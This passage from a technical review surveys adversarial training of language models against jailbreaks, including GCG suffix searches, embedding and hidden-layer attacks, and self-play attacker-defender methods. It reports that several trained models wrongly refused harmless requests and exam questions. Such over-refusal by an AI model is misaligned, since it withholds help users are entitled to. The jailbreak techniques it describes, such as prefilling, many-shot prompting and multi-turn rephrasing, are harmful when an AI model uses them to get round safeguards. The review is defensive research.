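| PAIR, repeated rewriting by a language model | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
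| TAP, rewriting along several branches | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate from 69.5% to 5.5%, but TAP's only from 66.5% to 60.8%. It protects best against searches that resemble the one used in training and worst against rephrasing, much as image classifiers mainly resist the kind of change they were trained on. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a developer may need to train on several different attacks. Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern, with token searches beating it far more often than rephrasing did. This may be because it was trained against human attackers, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

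The comparison with Zephyr overstates what the search contributed. When nobody attacked the models, Zephyr complied with about 65% of harmful requests and R2D2 with 14.2%, so part of the gain comes from learning to refuse. The refusals also didn't carry over fully to new kinds of request. Without an attack, R2D2 complied with only 1% of the self-contained requests that make up half the test. The rate works out to about 27% for the other half, which ask for copyrighted text or come with a background passage.

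A low success rate for GCG can mean that few working suffixes exist or that the search fails to find them. Mazeika and colleagues showed that GCG could not reach a low loss on the R2D2 model, which fits either explanation. Suffixes optimised on four other models, without R2D2's gradients, never worked on it. This counts somewhat against the idea that R2D2 merely blocks the search, but suffixes made for other models are much easier for it to resist than suffixes made for it.

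R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality in ordinary conversation, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat model built from the same base. Xhonneux and colleagues later found that R2D2 refused many harmless requests. Training on embeddings, which takes less compute, soon surpassed it. R2D2 still shows that a model can learn from a discrete search, and that the resulting protection can be narrow.

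### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes give an attacker more possible attacks to choose from, but they also make each training attack take more compute to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a developer can train on shorter suffixes than the attacker uses. To defend against suffixes of length M, it should be enough to train on suffixes whose length grows as √M.

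This claim is about how fast the training suffixes must grow as the attacker's get longer, so it does not mean that training on 10-token suffixes is enough against 100-token ones. Suppose that training on 10-token suffixes gives adequate protection against 30-token ones. If the attacker then moves to 120 tokens, four times as many, the developer needs to train on 20, twice as many.

Fu and colleagues prove a version of this for a much simpler model. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear rule, each an input of d numbers with its correct output, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. The model is a linear transformer, a stripped-down relative of the network in a chat model. An attacker adds further examples at the end and may shift each of their inputs by a limited distance. If training uses a suffix of a examples and the test uses b, the error under attack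 is at most of the order

d + d²/N + N² · b²/a⁴

The suffix lengths appear only in the last term. Training against a suffix of *a* examples works like a penalty on large weights that grows roughly as *a*², so it shrinks the model's weights by a factor of about *a*². An attack with a suffix of *b* examples causes a squared error proportional to *b*² times the square of the weights. The error therefore scales as *b*²/*a*⁴, which stays constant if *a* grows as √*b*.

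This result is far from applying to chat models. The proof assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt, and it analyses an upper limit on the training loss because the inner maximisation is too hard to solve exactly. The bound is also very loose. It is always at least four times the error of a model that answers 0 to every question, so it can't show that the trained model is both robust and useful.

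The experiments are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting. For Vicuna, that training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

Under GCG, the success rate rose with √M_test/M_train, the ratio of the square root of the test length to the training length, with a correlation above 0.7 for every model. This supports the general idea but not the square root in particular, since other ratios that rise with the test length and fall with the training length might fit as well. The correlation was less consistent for four other suffix attacks. Two hardly ever succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain, and the other two showed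 a clear relation only on some models.

The models lost some quality on ordinary requests, but their answers were still roughly as good as those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Protection against attacks without suffixes varied. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded against Vicuna 76% of the time before training and never after training on 20-token suffixes. PAIR, which uses a language model to rephrase the request, succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Longer training suffixes therefore gave no further protection against PAIR.

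## What happens when the search runs over embeddings and hidden layers?

A search over embeddings avoids the jumps between tokens that make GCG slow. In the earlier example, where the loss is (e − 1)² and the current token is at 0, a swap to the token at 3 overshoots the minimum. A continuous attack can instead move the vector to 0.1 and recompute the gradient there. It is an open question whether protection learned at a point like 0.1, which corresponds to no token, carries over to real text.

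Before chat models, two methods from 2020, FreeLB and SMART, already used this technique. They trained BERT, a model for interpreting text, on shifted embeddings, mainly to make it more accurate on new text. Xhonneux and colleagues later asked whether the same search could protect a text generator against jailbreaks.

### How much computation it saves

The search takes 10 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass through the model. One attack therefore takes 20 passes, compared with 2,570 for the five GCG steps in R2D2.

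For a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for C-AdvIPO and 234,000 for C-AdvUL. C-AdvUL makes 780 updates with 64 examples each, but it attacks only eight of the 64, and the rest are ordinary conversations. Its total is therefore well below the nearly one million passes it would need at 20 passes for every example. The paper's headline saving of 299 times compares R2D2 with C-AdvIPO. The same counts give a saving of about 708 times for C-AdvUL.

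Both ratios depend on how one counts R2D2's passes. Xhonneux and colleagues assume 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, taken from R2D2's published code, but Mazeika and colleagues' paper describes 500 updates with eight attacks each. By the paper's figures, R2D2 would need about 10 million passes, which is about 19 times as many as C-AdvIPO and 44 times as many as C-AdvUL. Sheshadri and colleagues, who ran both R2D2 and their own continuous method, found that R2D2 used more than 700 times as many passes but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The lower figures, though still large, are probably a better guide to what a developer would save.

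### Results on five small models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In their main text, they give ε as 5% to 10% of the average size of a token's vector, but their list of settings has 30% for the two smallest models under C-AdvUL. They then attacked each model with real text, using 40 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent for four of the models.

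| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none added | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2B | C-AdvUL | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma 2B | C-AdvIPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | none added | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | C-AdvUL | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | C-AdvIPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | C-AdvUL | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
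| Zephyr 7B | none added | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | C-AdvUL | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The paper's table labels the last row C-AdvIPO, but the text gives the same PAIR figure for C-AdvUL. On Llama 2, the fifth model, C-AdvUL reduced GCG's success rate from 42.5% to 5%.

The protection carries over to text attacks, most reliably to GCG and AutoDAN and less well to PAIR's rephrasings. C-AdvUL made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini and changed it little on Mistral, but nearly stopped the attack on Zephyr. Nothing in the experiment explains why. R2D2 was also weak against PAIR, which succeeded 60% of the time in this test (40% according to the paper's text). The combined perturbation set in *MIXAT* addresses this weakness.

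With 40 behaviours, each successful attack adds 2.5 points to the success rate, and a result of zero is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The claim of "100% robustness" for Phi-3-Mini with C-AdvIPO is therefore subject to the same uncertainty. The same model gave harmful answers 17.5% of the time when the prompt contained 64 examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests, although training with C-AdvUL instead reduced that attack's success rate to zero.

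These experiments are also a first check on whether C-AdvIPO's reference model can replace the utility data that C-AdvUL uses. On MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale, Phi-3-Mini's score fell from 8.14 to 7.53 with C-AdvIPO and to 7.39 with C-AdvUL. Gemma's score fell from 5.76 to 4.58 and 4.64, respectively. On these two models, the reference model preserved answer quality about as well as the utility data did.

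### Refusing a style of request

Most HarmBench requests are commands, and R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased that way. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely, and that it made the same distinction for harmful requests.

A set of 40 harmless commands tested whether the models refused harmless requests. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. After C-AdvUL, Gemma and Mistral answered all of them, but Phi-3-Mini fell from 97.5% to 65%. With C-AdvIPO instead, Phi-3-Mini answered 90%. Another test reworded harmful requests politely, with no other attack. Mistral complied with 42.5% of these before C-AdvUL and 15% afterwards, while Zephyr went from 52.5% to none.

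Zephyr did well after C-AdvUL, but it also began refusing exam questions, a problem that didn't show up with the harmless commands. Xhonneux and colleagues gave the models 5,700 exam questions in the normal chat format. Zephyr without adversarial training refused none, Zephyr trained with C-AdvUL refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308. Developers usually run such exams without the chat format, and these refusals don't appear then.

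### Does the search itself help?

To test whether fine-tuning on refusals improves robustness without any attack during training, Xhonneux and colleagues ran C-AdvIPO on unaltered prompts. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one behaviour in each case. C-AdvIPO's benefit against GCG therefore came from the search.

A single search step was enough to lower GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points. Catastrophic overfitting can't explain this result, because GCG differs from the attack used in training. However, a result from one small model is little evidence of how often catastrophic overfitting might happen.

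Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. Both numbers fit only a sample of four models, probably four copies of Gemma that differed only in the ε used for training. The correlation suggests that resistance to both attacks changes together as a developer raises ε. Four versions of one model can't show whether a continuous attack would correctly rank models from different families.

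They also ran the continuous attack with no limit on the shift, and it broke every model. This is a useful check for obfuscated gradients, because a model that only blocked the search would have resisted the unlimited attack too.

### Latent adversarial training

The search can also act deeper in the network. A language model is a stack of layers. Cut the stack at one layer and call the lower part f and the upper part g, so that the model's output for a prompt x is g(f(x)). The value f(x) contains a vector of hidden activations for each token. Latent adversarial training adds a shift δ to these vectors and trains the model to give the safe answer y anyway:

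min over θ of E[ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y) ]

In the untargeted version, which Casper and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, δ* is the allowed shift that raises this loss most. The attacker of Sheshadri and colleagues steers toward the harmful target ŷ instead:

δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ)

Sheshadri and colleagues use both answers in the full loss for each side. They run PGD at four layers at once, spaced through the network, and give each layer its own limit. The attacker may shift only the activations at the prompt's positions, because the two sides train on different answers. In jailbreak tests, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

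Proponents of searching over hidden layers argue that fine-tuning tends to suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and that hidden layers represent a prompt more abstractly than its words do. If many differently worded jailbreaks produce similar activations, then a single change to the activations can represent all of them during training. This is a hypothesis, and the jailbreak experiments test whether the training makes models more resistant to jailbreaks more than they test whether those jailbreaks produce similar activations.

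The main test on Llama 3 8B compared plain refusal training with refusal training under attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers. Plain refusal training uses toward and away losses on unattacked prompts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

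| Attack | Before | Refusal training | With both kinds of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Here refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction for every attack except PAIR, which it made slightly more successful. This differs from the result for C-AdvIPO without attacks, so how much the search contributes evidently depends on the loss and the model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their automatic grader often counted harmless answers as successful attacks, so the true success rates may be lower.

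The Llama 3 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hidden-layer shifts from that of the embedding shifts. On Llama 2, training with both kinds of shift produced a more robust model on average than training with embedding shifts alone. Jailbreaks found by hand still worked on the Llama 3 model.

Training on shifted activations can also damage a model's ordinary behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the model stable by alternating this training with training on ordinary conversations for Llama 2, and by using their divergence penalty for Llama 3. The penalty generally worked better. With it, Llama 3 lost 2.5 points on an exam benchmark and hardly anything on MT-Bench.

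### Why should impossible vectors help against possible text?

For image classifiers, the attacks used in training and testing usually come from the same perturbation set. The embedding ball doesn't overlap with text attacks in this way. If two token vectors have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, so a ball whose radius is 5% or even 30% of the length is too small to reach from one to the other. A suffix attack also adds tokens that weren't in the original prompt. A worst-case guarantee over the ball therefore wouldn't cover token substitutions or suffix attacks.

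Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove that training on shifted embeddings can protect against altered inputs. The proof builds on Fu and colleagues' theory of suffix length, which uses a linear transformer that infers a rule from worked examples. The new model first multiplies every input by an embedding matrix. During training, the attacker shifts each embedded example by at most ε. At test time, the attacker shifts the raw inputs of the last few examples.

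As in the earlier proof, Fu and Wang work with an upper limit on the training loss, and they solve for the model that minimises it. The solution is easiest to follow with one-dimensional inputs whose average square is 1. The rule is y = wx, the embedding multiplies x by a number s, and the prompt is long. The trained model then predicts

ŷ = c · (average of xᵢyᵢ) · x_new, with c = s²/(s² + ε²)

The average of xᵢyᵢ is close to w, so the prediction would be right with c = 1, which is the value that training without attacks gives. With s = 1, training at ε = 0.5 gives c = 0.8, and training at ε = 1 gives c = 0.5.

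An attacker who shifts the raw inputs changes the average, and c multiplies that change too. Training at ε = 1 therefore halves the damage from an attack on the inputs, even though the training used only attacks on embeddings. The same training also halves the correct prediction. As in the suffix theory, this acts like a penalty on large weights.

For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

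C₁ · A · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

A grows with the strength of the test attack, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ε. The σ's are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest is σ_min. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller. Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why continuous training works on chat models.

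That conclusion goes well beyond the proof. The constant C₂ never shrinks, and as ε grows without limit, c falls to 0 and the model answers 0 to every question. The bound therefore can't be used to distinguish this useless model from a robust one. The singular values are also those of the trained matrix, so they may change with ε. In the one-dimensional case, multiplying both s and ε by 10 leaves c unchanged, and the simplified training loss falls as s grows. Minimizing this loss therefore favors enlarging the embeddings until the attacker's shifts hardly matter, which would undo the protection.

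The proof also relies on linearity to extend robustness from small shifts to large ones, which is the step that needs explaining. In a linear model, reducing the response to small shifts reduces the response to large ones in the same proportion, so the size of the ball is no obstacle. A chat model isn't linear, so it could ignore every small shift of a token's vector and still respond strongly to a different token. Fu and Wang have shown one way that robustness can pass from embeddings to inputs, but whether chat models gain it this way is still an empirical question.

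### A penalty on uneven embeddings

The bound suggests a modification. The fraction grows when some singular values are very large or one is very small. With ε close to zero, for example, values of 3 and 1 make it 82, while values of 2 and 2 make it 2. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the C-AdvUL loss,

β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value. They call the method ER-CAT and tested it on six models with 100 harmful behaviours and five attempts at each. The table gives GCG's success rate and, as a measure of usefulness, how often a judge model preferred each model's ordinary answers to those of Davinci003. All figures are percentages.

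| Model | GCG: before | C-AdvUL | ER-CAT | Preferred: before | C-AdvUL | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

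Fu and Wang read this as a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. That is fair for Vicuna, which lost a little robustness but kept much better answers, and for Llama 2, which became more robust and lost little usefulness. On Llama 3.1, usefulness fell by another 16 points and the attack results were mixed. GCG succeeded slightly less often, but the success rate of BEAST, a similar token search, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

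The experiment also doesn't show that the penalty caused the gains. ER-CAT gives the toward and away losses a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in C-AdvUL, and a lower weight on refusing would by itself tend to keep a model useful. The experiment doesn't include C-AdvUL at 0.1 without the penalty, which would help separate the two effects. Varying β from 0.2 to 1 produced no clear trend, which slightly weakens the case for the method, since β multiplies its only new term. Fu and Wang suspect that their optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the change in β.

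They also didn't test the theory's main prediction, since they kept ε at 0.05 throughout. The nearest evidence is from Xhonneux and colleagues, who varied ε on Gemma. Their main text reports more robustness and less ordinary ability at larger ε, as the theory predicts. But an appendix describes the opposite trend for the same experiment, so this support is shaky.

The table shows that C-AdvUL can make a model much less useful. Mistral went from winning 91% of comparisons to winning 16%. In the earlier experiments, Mistral lost only about one point on MT-Bench, but PAIR still succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% in Fu and Wang's version. The two teams used different releases of Mistral and different settings, so the comparison is loose, but Fu and Wang's model seems to have gained its resistance to rephrasing largely by becoming a poor assistant.

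### Training on personality statements

All these methods need a collection of harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model learns to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that express malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. The attacker shifts hidden activations to cause the wrong reply, and the developer trains the model to give the right one anyway. Training takes 5 to 10 minutes.

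On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, roughly matching latent adversarial training on harmful requests. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 75.4% to 73.7%. Le and colleagues also reversed the training, so that a model learned to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. TAP then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% before either kind of training and 6% after the original kind. Shifting activations therefore isn't enough, and the content of the statements matters too.

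The results on Llama 2 were much weaker. GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. A version tuned for more robustness lowered it to 16% but answered fewer harmless requests. Both models had been through their developers' safety training beforehand, and Llama 3 already refused most direct requests. Although the last stage of training used no harmful examples, the personality statements may have strengthened refusals that the models had learned from harmful examples earlier.

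The evidence that the method generalises is weaker than Le and colleagues suggest. On sets of harmful requests not used in training, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%, but they compared their model only with the untrained model on these sets. Their model also refused 97.3% of harmless requests designed to look harmful. They call it better calibrated than the model trained with latent adversarial training, which refused 99.6%, but neither would be much use to someone with an innocent question about a sensitive subject.

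They also retested the earlier methods and found some problems. Latent adversarial training reduced Llama 3's mathematics score from 75.4% to 45.8%, a loss that had not shown up on the exam benchmark or MT-Bench. The Llama 2 model they trained this way responded properly to only 13% of ordinary requests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 96% for theirs on a different set of requests. C-AdvUL raised PAIR's success rate against Llama 2 from 15% to 37%.

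## What happens when the attacker is a trained model?

PGD and GCG run each attack without using anything learned from earlier ones. A language model trained to write attacks can store what it learns in its parameters. When one of its prompts works, training makes it slightly more likely to write similar prompts. The developer trains the defending model on the same exchanges, so the model that performs the inner search learns alongside the defender.

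MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming, 2023) was an early method of this kind. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ge and colleagues updated an attacking model and a defending model over several rounds, but later researchers group MART with methods whose attackers are still partly fixed or work offline. Newer methods continually update both the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each piece of text and no gradient through the words.

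Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, have the attacker rewrite the same harmful request in several ways. The defender answers each version, and a judge model scores the answers. Each rewrite then gets the value

(r − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is its score. The update makes rewrites with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If one of four rewrites succeeds and scores 1 while the others score −1, the values are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four fail, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from them. An attacker therefore needs a defender that it can sometimes beat.

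### A game with a safety theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe safety training as a two-player game. The attacker A sends a prompt x, the defender D gives a response z, and a judge assigns a reward r(x, z) between −1 and 1. A harmful response scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. A bare refusal scores 0, since it is safe but unhelpful. The defender wants a high reward and the attacker a low one:

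min over A of max over D of E[r(x, z)]

Let V be the average reward at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender then responds safely to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends:

1. No prompt gives the defender an average reward below V, or the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt.
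2. V is at least 0, or the defender would do better by refusing everything.
3. The average reward is therefore at least 0 on every prompt, so the response can't be a harmful one, which would score −1.

The last step assumes that the defender always answers a given prompt the same way. If it chooses its answer at random, the theorem constrains only the average reward. Let p be the chance of a harmful response to a given prompt. The average reward on that prompt is at most (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and it must be at least V, so p can be as high as (1 − V)/2. With V = 0, the defender could answer a prompt harmfully half the time if its other answers earned the maximum reward.

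### Do the premises hold?

The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Balcan and colleagues showed that alternating updates can cycle instead of converging, even in simple classifier games. Checking for equilibrium is also as hard as the original problem, because it requires knowing that no other prompt would serve the attacker better. A developer who knew that would already know that the model was safe.

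The attacker in the proof can send any prompt, but in Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a given harmful or harmless request. It earns a bonus if the judge puts the rewrite in the same category as the original. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting version, which favours natural-sounding text. Strings like those GCG finds are therefore unlikely to come up in training.

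Liu and colleagues respond that one can treat such restrictions as rules of the game, and that the theorem then holds "verbatim" for attackers who obey them. This seems too strong, because the proof uses two strategies that break their rules. It compares the equilibrium with an attacker that sends one harmful prompt forever, but the rules require the attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts. It also compares the equilibrium with a defender that refuses everything, but the rules forbid the defender to refuse harmless requests. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could be used instead, but the proof would need reworking.

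The theorem also depends on the sizes of the training rewards. The defender gains h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and otherwise loses f. Refusing a harmless prompt therefore scores h − f, while a harmful response to a prompt that looks harmless scores f − h. The theorem requires the first score to be at least 0 and the second to be negative, so h must be larger than f. If h and f are equal, the harmful response scores 0, which counts as safe under the theorem.

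Finally, "safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge. If the judge misclassifies a harmful response as harmless, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so neither is trained to expose the error.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The model reasons privately before it writes, and its opponent sees only the final text. Half the starting requests are harmless, because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also mix in ordinary answers from the original model to preserve conversational quality.

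Liu and colleagues trained five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a large collection of attack prompts, fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. The model answered 96.0% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 94.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the WildJailbreak success rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, but the model's score for ordinary answers also dropped, from 24.7 to 21.4. Latent adversarial training, which they ran for comparison, stopped nearly all attacks on the same Llama model, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests.

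Attacks that adapt to the model remained a problem. X-Teaming, in which a language model plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B 88% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. PAIR's success rate fell further, from 30.5% to 18.5%.

Training the defender along with the attacker produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When they trained both through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. An attacker can keep repeating whatever works against a fixed defender, but a repeated tactic soon stops working if the defender is learning too.

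WildGuard was the judge in training and also scored many of the tests, so the defender might have learned only how to get good scores from WildGuard. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scored it with WildGuard. The WildJailbreak rate was slightly lower, at 44.1%, which is good evidence against overfitting to one judge. But other researchers did not reproduce one of the results. On a collection of role-play jailbreaks called DAN, Liu and colleagues measured a drop from 39.0% to 22.2%. Wen and colleagues tested the released version of the same model and found 32.7% before training and 32.3% after. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports 36.3% both before and after training.

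### MAGIC and the stricter equilibrium

Wen and colleagues object that a Nash equilibrium allows the random harmful responses described above. They replace it with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which treats the game as a sequence of moves. The attacker sends a prompt, and the defender sees it before responding. The defender must give the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker would never send.

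A defender that always responds optimally gives only responses with the highest reward. It can always refuse, which scores at least 0, so the highest reward is also at least 0. The defender is therefore safe on every response it might give, not just on average.

The stronger theorem, though, rests on a stronger premise, that the defender has the best response to every prompt. The proof shows that such a defender has a safe response to every prompt, which is close to restating the goal, and it does not depend on what the attacker does. Training, however, can improve responses only to the prompts that the attacker actually writes and to any others to which the improvement carries over.

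MAGIC also uses two separate models, because Wen and colleagues expect attack and defence to pull a shared set of parameters in conflicting directions. Llama 3.1 8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained the attacker on thousands of examples covering 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning supplied by a stronger model. They then alternated between the models, freezing one while updating the other. The attacker began to combine strategies it had learned separately, such as role-play and switching languages.

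WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 70.1% of the time against the original model, 44.2% after Self-RedTeam training and 19.8% after MAGIC training. Qwen3Guard judged these results and had also scored MAGIC's training, so the comparison may favour MAGIC. With ten attempts at each harmful behaviour, X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks still elicited 85.4% of the behaviours from the MAGIC model, compared with 94.9% from the original. MAGIC also made the larger Qwen2.5 14B less useful, lowering its score for ordinary answers from 38.1 to 31.0, whereas Self-RedTeam raised it to 42.5.

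### Why AdvGame drops the zero-sum form

AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, gives the attacker its own objective. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can succeed by making the defender produce harmless gibberish, as in untargeted attacks on hidden layers.

AdvGame instead has the attacker aim for the response that suits the other category of request. On a harmful request, the defender should offer safe information on a related subject, and the attacker tries to make it comply. On a harmless request, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to make it deflect. Gibberish helps neither side, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one category for the other, which is also how a rephrased jailbreak works.

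It also uses separate models, partly to avoid conflicting gradients and partly because a model that will write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is itself unsafe. In Self-RedTeam, the model that the developer wants to release has been rewarded for writing such attacks.

The judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models are often more reliable at comparisons than at giving absolute scores. Both players also pay a penalty for moving away from their starting versions. With this penalty, the game has a single equilibrium if each player can choose its probabilities freely for every prompt. For any two responses z₁ and z₂, the defender at equilibrium satisfies

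D(z₁)/D(z₂) = [D₀(z₁)/D₀(z₂)] · exp((R₁ − R₂)/β)

where D₀ is the starting model, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards, and β is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.1. A harmful response that was possible before training therefore never reaches a probability of exactly zero. If the judge prefers the safe response 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1 and the harmful response becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the safe one. If the judge prefers it only 55% of the time, the factor is about 7. An uncertain judge thus weakens the result even if training works perfectly.

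The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5 7B on HarmBench behaviours. The first three columns of figures come from Wen and colleagues and the last three from the AdvGame paper. Both teams tested the Self-RedTeam model that Liu and colleagues released.

| Attack | Before | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | Before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
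| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

AdvGame does best against PAIR and TAP, which rephrase requests in ordinary language as its own attacker does. It does no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, and the paper leaves such unreadable attacks to filters that reject improbable text. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, does better against GCG than against PAIR and TAP.

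Ordinary answers from Qwen2.5 7B improved on one test and got slightly worse on another. AdvGame sharply reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

### Does training the attacker help?

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame each compared a trained attacker with a fixed alternative. Self-RedTeam used a fixed set of prompts, MAGIC used the attacker as it was before the game began, and AdvGame used an attacker that learned only to use the right output format. The table gives WildJailbreak success rates and a score for ordinary answers, in percent.

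| Method and model | Attack success: fixed | Trained | Ordinary answers: fixed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7 | 19.8 | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | 16.6 | 8.5 | 61.8 | 61.3 |

Training the attacker made the model more robust in two of the three cases. In MAGIC, it made the model less robust but much more useful. The full MAGIC defender answered 94.5% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 81.2% for the defender trained against a frozen attacker. A learning attacker that also disguises harmless requests may teach the defender to refuse more selectively, which is a different benefit from blocking more attacks.

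In AdvGame, training the attacker mattered less than some other choices. HarmBench's ready-made attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against the full method, and freezing the attacker raised this rate only to 5.1%. Having the judge score responses one at a time raised it to 14.1%. The full method generates its training text from a running average of each model's recent parameters, and using the current parameters instead raised the rate to 19.9%.

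One variant of AdvGame keeps the separate models and goals but trains on absolute scores, much as Self-RedTeam does. Its WildJailbreak rate was 22.3%, against 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for full AdvGame. Using separate models and goals may therefore account for a good part of AdvGame's improvement over Self-RedTeam, and the training technique for most of the rest. The comparison is loose because the methods also use different judges.

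### GPT-Red

These experiments used small models and at most 16 chips. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a much larger version for prompt injection. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained an attacker with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI measured all the results below on its own systems.

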